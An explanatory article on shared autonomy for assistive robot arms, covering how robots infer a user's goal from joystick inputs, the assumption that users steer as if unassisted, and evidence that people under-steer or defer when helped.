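# How People Change Their Inputs When a Robot Assists Them, and What This Does to Goal Inference in Shared Autonomy

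## How a robot guesses a goal from joystick inputs and helps to reach it

In shared autonomy, a person's commands and the robot's own assistance together determine how the robot moves. It lies between teleoperation, where a person steers every motion, and full autonomy, where the robot does the task alone. *Shared Control/Autonomy*, a 2026 review by Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, traces the term "shared control" to NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in the early 1970s, when engineers wanted to operate robots in space but signal delays and poor sensing made direct steering impractical. The term "shared autonomy" appeared about twenty years later, and the two are now largely interchangeable. Assistive robotics is the most common application today, accounting for 49 of the 195 recent papers in the review.

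In a typical case, a person with limited arm movement has a robot arm mounted on their wheelchair. The table ahead has a cup on the left and a bowl on the right. The person wants the cup and pushes a joystick. The robot has a camera and can plan a path to either object, but it has to infer from the joystick which one the person wants.

### Why steering the arm is hard

Moving a gripper freely takes seven degrees of freedom, or independent kinds of motion: three for position, three for orientation and one for opening and closing. A joystick usually offers two or three. The common workaround is mode switching, in which the user presses buttons to change what the joystick controls. One mode moves the gripper through space, another turns the wrist, and a third opens and closes the fingers.

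In *Assistive Teleoperation of Robot Arms via Automatic Time-Optimal Mode Switching* (2016), Herlant, Holladay and Srinivasa measured how much time people spend changing modes. Six able-bodied people used a three-axis joystick and a Kinova arm to dial a telephone, pour water and unscrew a jar. On average, they spent 17.4% of their time changing modes, while the arm stood still. The time per switch did not fall significantly over half an hour and more than 100 switches per person. The researchers also interviewed three people who used such an arm every day at home. All three found mode changes difficult. Eating took so many separate movements that they often gave up and relied on a caregiver.

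Mode switching is still the standard, according to *Point and Go* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). With conventional modes, its 11 non-disabled participants needed about 112 seconds and 11 mode switches for each of three kitchen tasks. A better choice of axes reduced this to 77 seconds and 7 switches. In *LAMS* (2025), a language model picks the mode instead of the person. These improvements make the arm easier to steer, but the person still has to steer it all the way. A robot that has identified the cup as the goal can do more, for instance by turning the wrist for the grasp while the person only pushes forward.

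### From joystick input to belief

Most goal-inferring systems follow the same steps. Let x be the robot's state, such as the position of its gripper, and let u be the user's input, here the direction the person pushes the stick. The robot starts with a list of candidate goals g, in this case the cup and the bowl, and assigns each a probability b(g). These probabilities are the robot's belief, and they add up to one. If nothing favours either object at the start, each gets 0.5.

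To learn from an input, the robot needs a user policy: a rule stating how likely a person with goal g is to give input u in state x. The usual choice is the Boltzmann-rational user, which Aronson and Short (2024), in *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems*, write as

p(u | x, g) ∝ exp(β Q_g(x, u)).

Q_g(x, u) is the value of giving input u in state x when the goal is g. It is high for inputs that bring the gripper closer to g and low for inputs that move it away. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the robot gets probabilities by dividing the expression by its sum over all the inputs the person could have given. The parameter β sets how reliably the person picks good inputs. At β = 0, the inputs are random and carry no information about the goal. As β grows towards infinity, the modelled person always picks the best input. In between, the person makes mistakes, and bad mistakes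 are exponentially rarer than small ones. The formula has no term for the robot's help, so for a given state and goal, the predicted inputs are the same with or without that help.

Bayes' rule then turns each input into a new belief:

new b(g) = p(u | x, g) × old b(g) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to one.

One update shows the arithmetic. Put the gripper at the origin, with the cup 0.6 units to the left and 0.8 ahead, and the bowl 0.6 to the right and 0.8 ahead. Both are then exactly one unit away. For Q, take the simple form that Aronson and Short use for motion through free space, the dot product of the input with the vector from gripper to goal, which measures how well the two line up. The person pushes the stick straight at the cup, so u = (−0.6, 0.8). This gives

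Q_cup = (−0.6)(−0.6) + (0.8)(0.8) = 1.00

Q_bowl = (0.6)(−0.6) + (0.8)(0.8) = 0.28.

With β = 1, the ratio of the two likelihoods is exp(1.00) to exp(0.28), or 2.72 to 1.32. The objects are equally far away, so the sums over possible inputs are equal and cancel. Starting from 0.5, the belief in the cup rises to 2.72 / (2.72 + 1.32), about 0.67. A second identical push, before the gripper has moved noticeably, raises it to 0.81. If the person had pushed straight ahead instead, both values would have been 0.8 and the belief would not have changed.

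The belief depends heavily on the choice of β. At β = 5, the first push alone would have moved the belief to 0.97. Earlier systems typically fixed β at 1, as *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) notes. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) instead fitted it to 1,968 cursor movements whose goals were known, and got 10. The two values are not directly comparable, because β multiplies Q and each system scales Q differently. In both cases, the designer sets β before the person touches the joystick.

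### Predicting one goal and blending

Once it has a belief, the robot must decide how to move. The older approach picks the most probable goal, computes a command towards it and mixes that command with the user's. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, gave this "predict-then-blend" approach its general form. In the notation that recent papers use, the arm executes

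a = α a_R + (1 − α) a_H,

where a_H is the motion the person's input would produce without help, a_R is the robot's command and α, between 0 and 1, is the robot's share. Suppose the robot has settled on the cup while the person pushes straight ahead, so that a_H = (0, 1) and a_R = (−0.6, 0.8). With α = 0.5 the gripper moves along (−0.3, 0.9), somewhat to the left of where the person pointed.

Dragan and Srinivasa showed that many earlier kinds of assistance were special cases of this formula with different rules for α. A system that takes over near the object jumps from α = 0 to α = 1. A "virtual fixture" pulls the gripper back to a set path with some fixed strength. They proposed that α should depend on how confident the robot is in its prediction. They called assistance timid if α stays small even when confidence is high, and aggressive if α is large even when confidence is low. In a study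 with eight users, users preferred aggressive assistance on hard tasks but were split on easier ones. The longer journal version, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013), concluded that α should also depend on the individual user.

A cautious predict-then-blend system waits to help until one goal is more probable than the others, so it gives no help while its belief is 0.5 for each of two objects. On a crowded table, this wait may last for most of the reach.

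### Helping before the goal is clear

Yet in the scene above, the robot can give some help from the start, because both objects lie ahead and moving forward is useful whichever one the person wants. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) presents a method that chooses such help based on the probabilities of all the possible goals.

They treat assistance as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of acting step by step when part of the situation is hidden, in this case the person's goal. Solving it exactly is generally intractable, because the robot would have to work out, for every possible motion, what the person might do next, what it would learn from that, and how it should then respond, repeating this for each step until the task ends.

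Hindsight optimisation, also known as QMDP, replaces that calculation with a much easier one. The robot chooses its next motion as if all uncertainty about the goal will vanish immediately afterwards. Under that fiction there is only one uncertain step. For each goal, the robot computes the value Q_g(x, a) of making motion a now and then acting optimally for a goal it knows. It then averages these values using its belief,

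Q(b, x, a) = Σ_g b(g) Q_g(x, a),

and picks the motion with the highest average. (Javdani and colleagues work with costs and therefore look for the lowest, which amounts to the same thing.)

With the dot-product value from before, the best direction is the average of the directions to the two objects, weighted by belief. When the belief in each object is 0.5, the leftward and rightward parts cancel and the gripper goes straight ahead. After the first push, when the belief in the cup is 0.67, the gripper turns only partly towards the cup, heading about 15 degrees left of straight ahead while the cup lies about 37 degrees to the left. If the gripper is directly between two objects, moving towards one means moving away from the other, and in Javdani and colleagues' example the assistance grows in proportion to the robot's confidence. The method there behaves much like confidence-based blending.

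Because the robot plans as if it will learn the goal at the next step, it never moves just to find out what the goal is, for example by edging towards the bowl to see whether the person objects. Javdani and colleagues considered this acceptable, even desirable. The person's constant inputs provide information anyway, and a robot that kept testing its user would probably be frustrating.

A second simplification is somewhat at odds with that argument. In their experiments, they computed the value for each goal by assuming that the person stops steering and the robot finishes the task alone. This makes the values easy to calculate without a model of the user, although the belief that weights them still depends on one.

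The method also avoids an error in inferring the goal. Some earlier predictors used only the gripper's starting and current positions, but when the robot is helping, it causes part of that movement. If it pulls the gripper towards the cup and then treats the gripper's position as evidence for the cup, it becomes more confident in its existing guess. Javdani and colleagues therefore updated the belief from the user's inputs alone. In their user study, people finished sooner and steered less than under predict-then-blend, though they tended to prefer that simpler system. A 2018 extension applied the method to teams in which a person and a robot act separately on related goals.

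### How current systems infer intent and share control

The review by Hagenow and colleagues covers 195 papers published between 2020 and 2024 in three leading robotics venues. Joysticks, keyboards and similar devices were the most common form of input, appearing in 54 papers. Optimisation was the most frequent modelling approach, with 41 papers, followed by input blending with 32. Goal or intent inference appeared in only 22 but was becoming more common. (A paper can count under several headings.) Systems that explicitly infer a goal most often use the user's past inputs as evidence, sometimes supplemented by eye movements, and often combine the user's command with the robot's through a weighted average.

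Systems from 2026 largely keep to this design. Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026) still call predict-and-blend the standard approach in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, but they use a language model to generate the list of goals. The model receives a description of the scene, proposes likely tasks, such as opening the oven, and revises the list as the work proceeds. As in earlier systems, the likelihood of an input grows exponentially with β times the cosine of the angle between the person's command and the robot's command for each goal. The person has full control until the belief in one goal passes 0.8. The robot's share of control is then 0.1, so the person can always override it. The robot stops assisting if the input points away from every proposed goal. Twelve participants finished tasks about as fast as with direct teleoperation, but spent less of that time steering.

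Other designs let the robot's share of control vary continuously. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, also model the user as Boltzmann-rational, valuing progress towards the goal and disliking effort. The robot's share grows as its confidence rises above a threshold and as the gripper nears the object, and the robot takes over completely if the person lets go of the joystick. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) selects the single most likely goal and blends the user's and robot's commands linearly, much as Dragan and Srinivasa did. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) combines hindsight optimisation with blending. It averages the robot's commands over all the possible goals, weighted by their probability, and then blends the result with the user's command according to confidence.

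Other systems don't use a list of goals. Some learn from examples what expert motions look like and nudge the user's command towards them. *Assistron* (2026) starts from a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and instructions into robot motions. The network supplies a prior over motions, and *Assistron* treats the joystick command as a noisy measurement of the motion the person intends. It combines the two using Bayes' rule while the network is still generating the motion, so no averaging is needed afterwards. The designer still has to specify how a person's input relates to what the person wants.

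The evidence on how people use these systems is fairly limited. Of the 195 papers that Hagenow and colleagues reviewed, 41 had fewer than two participants, which usually meant there was no formal user study. The larger studies had a median of 10 participants. Most experiments lasted less than an hour, which gave people little time to get used to the help and change how they steer.

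## The assumption that users steer as if they had no help

In the user policy p(u | x, g), a person's input u depends only on the robot's state x and the person's goal g. Using this policy to interpret inputs while the robot is helping assumes that people steer as they would without help. *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance* (Aronson and Short, 2024) calls this the assumption of stationarity.

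### Three claims in one assumption

In principle, a person's policy could also depend on A, the assistance (the rule by which the robot turns inputs into help, including no help at all), and on n, the amount of experience the person has had. The stationarity assumption removes both,

p(u | x, g, A, n) = p(u | x, g) for every A and every n,

and keeps g the same from the start of the task to its end. It therefore combines three claims: the policy does not depend on the assistance, it does not change with experience, and the goal stays fixed during the task. Aronson and Short's term refers mainly to the assistance. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, also state the fixed goal outright. Their modelled user does not change goals or actions because of the help, and does not anticipate what the robot will do. Such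 a user may still change their mind about how to reach the goal, for example where to grip the cup.

Each claim can be false while the other two are true. For example, someone who has used a robot arm for years, both with and without assistance, might turn the wrist themselves before grasping a cup when assistance is off, but leave the wrist to the robot when it is on. If they stopped improving long ago and want the cup throughout, only the claim about assistance is false.

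If a newcomer practises without any help and their pushes become straighter over the first hour, this contradicts only the claim about experience. In real systems, people usually learn the controls and the help together. *One Body, Two Minds* (2026) describes tests of a partly autonomous robotic hand in which the average completion time fell from 306 seconds in the first trial to 251 in the second and 235 in the third, a total drop of 23.3%. The drop between the second and third trials was not statistically significant, and completion times do not show which inputs changed. *Adaptor* (2026) addresses inputs more directly. It describes a system that completes a motion from an operator's partial demonstration, and it interprets one trend in its results as a sign that operators' inputs move towards expert trajectories with experience. *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) lists changing user performance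 as one of three things that make intent hard to predict.

The goal can also change by itself. A person reaches for the cup, sees that it is empty and turns to the bowl. At every moment they push towards whatever they want, just as the policy predicts, but what they want has changed. (If they turn to the bowl because the robot is already heading there, the goal itself depends on the assistance.)

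### Random error and constant bias

A user can steer inaccurately and still have a stationary policy. Someone with a tremor, for example, gives inputs that scatter around the direction they intend. The parameter β accounts for this scatter, and the policy is stationary as long as the scatter is the same with and without help.

A constant bias doesn't break the assumption either. If the joystick is slightly twisted on its mount, every push may go ten degrees too far to the right. The Boltzmann formula then mispredicts the inputs in the same way every time, so the designer can measure the error in one session and correct it permanently. This doesn't work for adaptation, because a user measured under one kind of assistance, or none, steers differently under another.

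### Changed inputs and changed policies

People can give different inputs under assistance without having adapted to it. In the earlier example of the table with the cup ahead on the left and the bowl ahead on the right, a person who always pushes straight at the cup starts by pushing about 37 degrees to the left. If the robot, still unsure of the goal, carries the gripper 0.4 units straight ahead, the cup is then 0.6 units to the left and only 0.4 ahead, so the same rule produces a push 56 degrees to the left. A recording would show the person steering more sharply with help than without it, as if to correct the robot, although the person's policy has not changed.

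A person adapts to the assistance if they give a different input with it on than with it off, in the same state and with the same goal. Suppose the gripper is at that second point and the person still wants the cup. If they push the joystick 56 degrees to the left with the assistance off, but let go of the joystick with the assistance on, their policy depends on the assistance.

Over a whole session, the share of inputs equal to u is

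Σ_x d_A(x) p(u | x, g),

where d_A(x) is the fraction of time the robot spends in state x under assistance A. Assistance nearly always changes d_A, because its purpose is to move the robot differently. The stationarity assumption concerns only p.

A drop in total joystick input is weak evidence that users adapt to assistance. A person who needs ten seconds of full joystick to reach a cup alone needs only five if the robot doubles the speed, so their total input halves with no change in their policy. This effect could partly explain the lower joystick totals that Javdani and colleagues measured under assistance.

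To show that the user's policy depends on the assistance, an experiment has to vary only the help and hold the state, the goal and the amount of practice constant. The state has to include everything the person might react to, such as the gripper's position and speed, the wrist angle, the active joystick mode and the positions of the objects. Researchers also need a way to identify the goal without relying on the inputs. In their feeding study, Javdani and colleagues asked people to say aloud which bite of food they wanted before steering towards it. The order of conditions also matters, because people who always try the assisted system last will have had more practice by then. A test of the claim about experience keeps the help the same and varies the practice.

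Inputs are easiest to compare at the start of a trial, since the arm begins in the same pose with or without help. Afterwards the paths diverge, and researchers have to find moments when the states match. Aronson and Short faced this difficulty in a study of a computer game in which people steered a ball to pop bubbles. They used the same sequence of bubble paths at every level of help, but the timing depended on what the players did, so the players saw different screens. The measured differences in input therefore combine the effect of different screens with any change in how players responded to a given screen. The participants' reports that they changed strategy are more direct evidence of a changed policy.

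### The argument against the assumption

The argument against stationarity, which draws largely on Aronson and Short, is that users see the robot depart from their commands, and people learn to control things from this kind of feedback. Their policy therefore comes to depend on the assistance, so the likelihood the robot uses in Bayes' rule is wrong.

Users may not always notice when a robot departs from their commands. Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015), in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, asked people to steer a moving dot into a square with two keys. In one condition, the computer ignored mistaken key presses, so the dot followed people's commands less closely, yet they performed better and felt more in control. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* describes this help as unnoticed. People who mistake the computer's corrections for their own skill have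 no obvious reason to change how they steer.

This objection is strongest for help that only removes mistakes. Coyle and colleagues gave people varying levels of help in hitting a target with a mouse. According to the review *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, participants were aware of the differences, and an indirect measure of their sense of control fell only under stronger help. An arm that starts moving by itself is even harder to miss. In their 2015 study, Javdani and colleagues told participants nothing about how the two systems differed, but the difference was obvious from the start of the first trial because only one system helped from the starting pose. One participant disliked the feeling that the robot had a mind of its own.

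Users can notice the help without learning how it works. Aronson and Short draw on motor learning theory, which holds that people learn to control a system by observing how its behaviour differs from what they expected. But a helping robot is hard to learn. Its response to a push depends on its belief about the user's goal, which users often cannot see, so the same push from the same place can have different results. Aronson and Short chose very simple tasks so that people could learn within a short session, and they accept that the ability to adapt may not carry over to harder ones. Practice doesn't improve everything, either. Herlant and colleagues found no significant speed-up in mode switching over half an hour.

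When people do learn, they may learn quickly. Users of the robotic hand had largely stopped improving by the second trial. A designer could let people practise and then measure their policy once it has settled. The claim about experience would then hold for practical purposes, but the designer would have to measure the policy with the assistance switched on.

It seems fairly safe to assume that users who have noticed and understood the help will change how they steer, though they may not all respond in the same way. Most people want the cup, and moving the stick is only a way to get it. Once they know that the robot will turn the wrist, turning it themselves is wasted effort. In the studies by Aronson and Short and by Javdani and colleagues, some users did leave more of the work to the robot. But some people like to stay in charge and might go on steering as before. Practice may also improve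 joystick skills that a person uses equally with the help on or off.

If a user's policy has changed, a likelihood that describes the old policy is wrong almost by definition. But the error may do little harm, because Bayes' rule depends only on how the likelihoods of an input compare across goals. If adaptation makes an input less likely by the same factor for every goal, the old likelihood gives the same belief as the new one.

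Simulations also suggest that an assistant can help even when its user model is wrong. Schaff and Walter (2020), in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, trained assistants with three simulated users: one that reacted late, one that made random errors and one that imitated human data. Every user did better with every assistant than alone. The late-reacting user even did better with the assistant trained on the error-prone user than with its own. However, only the assistant trained on the human-like user could stop that user from crashing. Schaff and Walter concluded that the training user must be similar enough to the real one, and noted that good models are hard to build because people tend to adapt. *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports similar results in a building game. When assistants were trained with one human model and tested with another, the simulated person usually completed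 at least as much of the structure with fewer actions.

These experiments test a mismatch between one simulated user and another. They don't test a user whose steering changes in response to the assistant. They therefore show that some errors in the user model are tolerable, but not that errors caused by the user's adaptation are.

### Why designers keep the assumption

At the end of their 2015 paper, Javdani and colleagues wrote that their model assumes that users don't consider the assistance when they steer or adapt their strategy to it. They hoped to relax this assumption, both when predicting goals and when choosing help, by extending the model to a stochastic game. In such a game, several players act repeatedly, their actions together determine what happens next, and each player's best action depends on what the others do. The user would be a player who chooses inputs with the robot's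 response in mind.

The 2017 paper kept the assumption that users don't adapt to the robot. Javdani and colleagues write that a model by Nikolaidis and colleagues, in which users do adapt, is more general but computationally intractable for continuous states and actions, such as those of a real robot arm. With non-adapting users and a simple cost function based on distance, their own system could update its belief about the user's goal and choose how to help 50 times a second, which is fast enough to feel responsive.

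Modeling how people adapt to a robot's help is also circular. If a designer records people steering with help and fits a new user policy to the recordings, the robot will infer goals differently and so help differently. People will then respond to the new help, and the recordings will no longer show how they steer. As Aronson and Short point out, the stationarity assumption avoids this loop. In *Learning User Models During Shared Autonomy* (2016), Javdani, Bagnell and Srinivasa proposed working through it in rounds. The robot starts with a model of unassisted steering, collects data while helping, refits the model to all the data so far, and repeats. They had implemented the method in a small grid world but had not yet tested it with people.

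The practical argument for the assumption is that systems built on it work. In the 2017 feeding study, people used a joystick to place a fork above a bite of food. With hindsight optimisation, this took 18.5 seconds on average. The predict-then-blend system took 29.4 seconds on average just to reach the confidence level at which it started helping. Eight of the 22 participants never had to switch modes under hindsight optimisation. More recently, 12 people tested BRACE, the system from *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, on a cursor task. With BRACE they succeeded 98.3% of the time, against 72.1% without help, and took 3.3 seconds instead of 8.4.

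Although gains like these are a good reason to use the systems, they don't provide much evidence that people steer as they would without help. Aronson and Short suggest that some of the improvement may come from users learning to take advantage of the help. If so, the assumption is false, and the change in how people steer is part of why the results improved.

### A different assumption for planning

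Javdani and colleagues used the stationary policy to infer the goal, but they used a different model of the same person to choose the robot's next motion. Calculating the value of a motion requires an assumption about what the person will do afterwards. The 2017 paper describes three options, in which the robot samples future inputs from the user policy, uses the most likely input at each step, or sets all further input to zero and assumes that it will finish the task alone. The experiments, like those of 2015, used the third option.

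At each moment, the robot therefore interprets the user's latest input as if the user were steering without help, and plans its next motion as if the user were about to stop giving input.

A robot that plans this way cannot predict when its motion will make the user push back. Javdani and colleagues said in 2016 that they had made the assumption for computational reasons and would have to relax it to keep the robot from fighting the user. They proposed simulating the user's responses for a few steps and using a rough estimate of the cost after that.

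Neither model describes a user who responds to the robot's help. Someone who sits back and lets the robot work fits the planning model quite well but doesn't fit the model used for inference.

### The users assumed in two systems from 2026

BRACE still infers goals by assuming a fixed, noisily rational user. The likelihood of an input falls exponentially with a weighted combination of two errors: how far the push points away from the goal (weight 0.7) and how far its strength departs from the ideal (weight 0.3). The ideal strength shrinks as the cursor nears a goal, so a light push can fit a near goal better than a distant one. Because the formula has no term for assistance, this can happen even if the person is pushing lightly because the robot is helping.

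Unlike most earlier systems, BRACE adjusts its goal inference during training to improve performance on the task. In one comparison, the success rate was 81.5% with the inference frozen and 94.9% with joint training. But a simulated user provided the inputs during training and in two of the three final evaluations. Joint training makes the belief more useful for choosing help, but it doesn't model how a person's steering changes in response to that help. The researchers leave for future work a user model that becomes personalised over time.

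*Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (Sha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a copilot for fine work such as threading a nut. The copilot adds small corrections to the operator's commands without explicitly inferring a goal. Sha and colleagues trained it in simulation with a stand-in for the operator, made from less than five minutes of recorded steering. The stand-in picks one of the recorded commands close to the current one and replays the short sequence that followed it, with some random disturbance. Sha and colleagues say this method relies on people acting consistently "with or without assistance".

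In a study with 16 participants, the copilot raised success at nut threading by up to 30%. It was also tested on three tasks with four simulated users it had not trained with. It improved progress in 9 of the 12 combinations and reduced it by one to six percentage points in the other three. As in the earlier simulations, none of these simulated users adapted to the copilot while working with it. Sha and colleagues name the assumption as a limitation, say that real users may develop new strategies once a copilot is present, and suggest updating the simulated user during use.

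Some recent work does not assume that people follow a fixed policy. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) writes the person's input as μ(x, t), an unknown function of the state that may change over time. The robot keeps updating its model of the person's behaviour as they work together. This allows for practice and fatigue as well as responses to the robot. But the assistance is not a separate variable in μ, so the formula alone doesn't predict how the person would respond to a different kind of help.

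## Doing less: light steering and leaving the work to the robot

A person who knows that the robot will help them reach the cup can steer less. Under-steering means giving a smaller or less complete command than the person would give without assistance, in the same state and with the same goal. If the cup is ahead and to the left, a person under-steers by pushing the stick only halfway, or by pushing it left but not forward. Deferring means giving little or no input because the person expects the robot to do the work. Researchers can detect under-steering by comparing a recording with an unassisted one, but they can't identify deferring from a recording alone because it depends on why the person gave so little input.

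### What a silent joystick can mean

Suppose the joystick stays at zero for three seconds while the arm moves towards the cup. The person may be deferring to the robot, but they may also be looking at their phone or have a tired hand. They may also have nothing to correct because the arm is already moving the way they want.

These reasons for steering less are easier to tell apart when something changes. If the arm veers towards the bowl, a deferring or satisfied person corrects it, while a disengaged one doesn't. Fatigue builds up over a session and remains after the help is switched off, whereas a deferring person starts steering again once they know the help has gone. Satisfaction is the hardest to separate from deferring, since both last only while the robot does well. Timing offers a clue, because a deferring person may let go at the start of a reach, before the robot has shown where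 it is heading, but a satisfied person has to see the motion first.

An experiment with a therapy robot shows how disengagement differs from relying on help. In *Effect of visual distraction and auditory feedback on patient effort* (Secoli, Milot and colleagues, 2011), people with an arm weakened by a stroke followed a moving target while a robotic exoskeleton supported the arm. Without distraction, the 13 participants in the analysis carried about half their arm's weight and the robot carried the rest. When they also had to watch for symbols in the corners of the screen and click a mouse, their effort fell by about half and their tracking error doubled. A beep that sped up as the error grew brought both close to their earlier levels, and participants did the clicking task about as well as they had without the beep.

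The doubled error suggests that people had disengaged, because people who were deliberately relying on the robot would presumably have stepped in when its help was not enough. But the beep also increased effort among undistracted people, with no significant change in error. Even attentive people may do less than they could until something alerts them to their mistakes.

### A user who left one direction to the robot

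Javdani and colleagues recorded an apparent case of deferring in their 2015 user study. Ten people who had experience in robotics, but had never used this system, picked up a canteen, a block and a cup with a robot arm. One joystick moved the hand horizontally and another moved it up and down, so nobody had to switch modes. After some training, each person grasped each object once with hindsight optimisation and once with predict-then-blend.

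The blending system set its confidence at max(0, 1 − d/D), where d is the gripper's distance from the nearest object and D is a fixed range. Confidence was zero outside that range, so the person steered alone. The first part of a blending trial therefore shows roughly how someone steered without help.

Hindsight optimisation saved the most time (p = 0.006) and joystick input (p = 0.021) on the trials that had taken the most time or input with blending. This may partly be chance, since a blending trial that happened to go badly leaves more room for improvement. On a seven-point scale, participants felt more in control with blending (p = 0.007). They also said they would like to use blending more, with an average score of 4.9 against 4.1. When asked to choose, they averaged 2.9 on a scale where 1 meant blending and 4 meant no preference. Neither preference result was statistically significant.

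Shorter trials need less input anyway, so the individual recordings are more informative than the totals. Javdani and colleagues describe one user, who preferred hindsight optimisation, as letting the robot do most of the work and adding only enough input to direct it to the right object. In all three trials with that system, this user gave no input along the X axis. All three objects lay in the same direction along X, so the robot moved that way whichever one it predicted the user wanted.

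The states the arm passed through do not easily explain this. Every trial began with the gripper short of the objects along X, and someone steering as if unassisted would have pushed in that direction until it arrived. Disengagement and fatigue are also unlikely, because the person gave no input on this axis but did on the others. Satisfaction is still possible, but the person would have had to be satisfied from the first moment of all three trials, which is close to expecting the help.

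By contrast, participants who preferred blending often pushed against the help from hindsight optimisation. For one of them, Javdani and colleagues also calculated what the robot would have done if it had known the goal for certain, and the person's inputs sometimes opposed that motion too. The disagreement was therefore about more than which object to grasp, and the person seems to have wanted to reach it by a different path. Even so, this person finished faster with hindsight optimisation than with blending.

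Javdani and colleagues don't report how many of the ten people fell into each group. Preferences may also shift with practice. One participant disliked hindsight optimisation at first but came to prefer it slightly after learning how it behaved. A person could oppose the robot's help at first and later leave work to the robot.

### Aiming roughly and letting the robot do the rest

In their bubble-popping study, Aronson and Short compared three levels of assistance and asked people to explain what they did. The 24 participants, mostly students, used the arrow keys to steer a spiked ball into bubbles drifting around a screen. The ball could cross the window in under two-thirds of a second, which made precise steering difficult. Each person played for one minute at each level, with the order varied between people.

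The robot's share of control, α, was 0, 0.5 or 1. At α = 1, which Aronson and Short call guided autonomy, the robot moved the ball, and the player's key presses only affected its estimate of which bubble the player wanted. Players popped more bubbles as α increased.

After each game, players described their strategy and, from the second game on, said whether they had changed it. One researcher sorted the answers into themes, a second repeated the sorting, and they settled disagreements by discussion. The table shows how many of the 24 players gave an answer fitting each theme.

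| Theme of the answer | Direct control (α = 0) | Half-strength help (α = 0.5) | Guided autonomy (α = 1) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A specific tactic | 16 | 7 | 6 |
| Active control | 15 | 10 | 4 |
| Aiming at clusters of bubbles | 7 | 11 | 0 |
| Steering in a general direction | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| Following the robot | 2 | 7 | 18 |
| Random input | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Minimal input | 0 | 2 | 8 |

With half-strength help, many players steered towards a group of bubbles and left the precise movements to the robot. One said they "stopped caring about accuracy since the system took care of it for me". This is under-steering in the sense that the command is less complete, giving the general direction without the fine corrections.

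Under guided autonomy, some players let go of the keys, while others pressed them more or less at random. One "basically did almost nothing except maybe press a button every once in a while". Another thought that the robot found the bubbles by itself as long as someone was pressing buttons. Both had stopped steering, but counting the time spent pressing keys would make the second player look much more involved.

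The recorded inputs partly match these accounts. Players pressed keys for less of the game under guided autonomy than under direct control (p < 0.007) or half-strength help (p < 0.002). Aronson and Short report no significant difference between direct control and half-strength help on this measure.

They also added up how much players changed the direction of their input during each game. Switching from up to right, for example, counts as a turn of 90 degrees, and starting or stopping counts as 45. This total differed significantly between all three conditions, including between direct control and half-strength help (p < 0.02), in line with players' reports that they left fine corrections to the robot. Half-strength help therefore changed how people steered without significantly reducing how long they steered, so a designer who looked only at time would have seen no clear sign of the change.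 With only 24 people, though, the study could have missed a small reduction in time.

### Different screens or different strategies

Some of the change in input could have come from where the ball went. The ball moves at 1,000 pixels a second, so a player who reacts a fifth of a second late sends it 200 pixels too far, almost a third of the window's width, and has to reverse. Half-strength help removes part of this error, so a player who always pressed the key pointing most nearly at the closest bubble would have fewer overshoots to correct. Their input would change direction less even though they were following the same rule.

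Players with help also popped more bubbles, so they had to pick new targets more often, which should have increased turning. The published totals don't show whether this outweighed the effect in the other direction. The measured inputs alone therefore can't establish that players followed a new rule when the help was at half strength.

The case is stronger for guided autonomy. In the recordings, players held the same key for long stretches while the ball moved around the screen popping bubbles in every direction. A player aiming at bubbles would have needed to keep changing keys as the ball and the bubbles moved. Differences in the ball's position probably don't explain why people held one key, or none, when the same people steered differently under direct control.

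Several players said that they had first tried their old strategy and then dropped it. But asking people whether they changed their strategy may prompt them to find a change, and people can describe a tidy plan that they followed only loosely. Some of the patterns that players thought they had found in the bubbles may not have existed. Still, the recordings show that the players' behaviour did differ, and the reports make it less likely that different ball positions caused the whole difference.

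People do not always adapt by doing less. In the same paper, people managed to pick up cups with a robot arm even though its "assistance" pulled it away from the cups.

### Why effort fades when the help is good

The bubble players described deliberate choices, but people can also reduce their effort without deciding to. In rehabilitation robotics, where a machine moves a patient's limb during exercise, researchers call this slacking. Reinkensmeyer (2026), in *Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke*, defines it as an automatic, slow reduction in effort when the error in a movement is small.

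Emken, Benitez and Reinkensmeyer (2007), in *Human-robot cooperative movement training*, described this process with a simple rule. Their participants were ten unimpaired people walking on a treadmill with a robot attached to the lower leg. The robot pushed the leg upwards as it swung forward, so people stepped too high. Over tens of steps they learned to press down against the push. Written so that effort and load are both positive numbers, the rule is

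next effort = f × present effort + c × present error.

The factor f is below 1, so some effort disappears at every step. The gain c sets how much new effort each centimetre of error adds. The model treats the leg as a spring with stiffness K, so the error is the load the person has not cancelled, divided by K. Average values from earlier experiments with ten people were f = 0.76, c = 0.80 newtons per centimetre and K = 3.0 newtons per centimetre.

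If the load is 12 newtons, a person without help settles at an effort of 6.3 newtons and an error of (12 − 6.3)/3, or 1.9 centimetres. At each step, effort falls by 24%, about 1.5 newtons, and the error raises it by the same amount.

If a robot holds the leg exactly on course by supplying whatever force is missing, the person's effort keeps falling because there is no error to make them restore it. If the robot instead takes a fixed 6 newtons of the load, some error remains and the person's effort settles at about 3.2 newtons.

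| Steps since the help began | Effort when the robot removes all error (newtons) | Effort when the robot takes a fixed 6 newtons (newtons) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 1 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 3.3 |

The person follows the same rule throughout, but the rule depends on past effort and past error, and the robot's help changes both. Two people in the same position with the same goal can therefore give different inputs if only one of them has had help. The Boltzmann formula doesn't include past effort or error, so it can't represent this difference.

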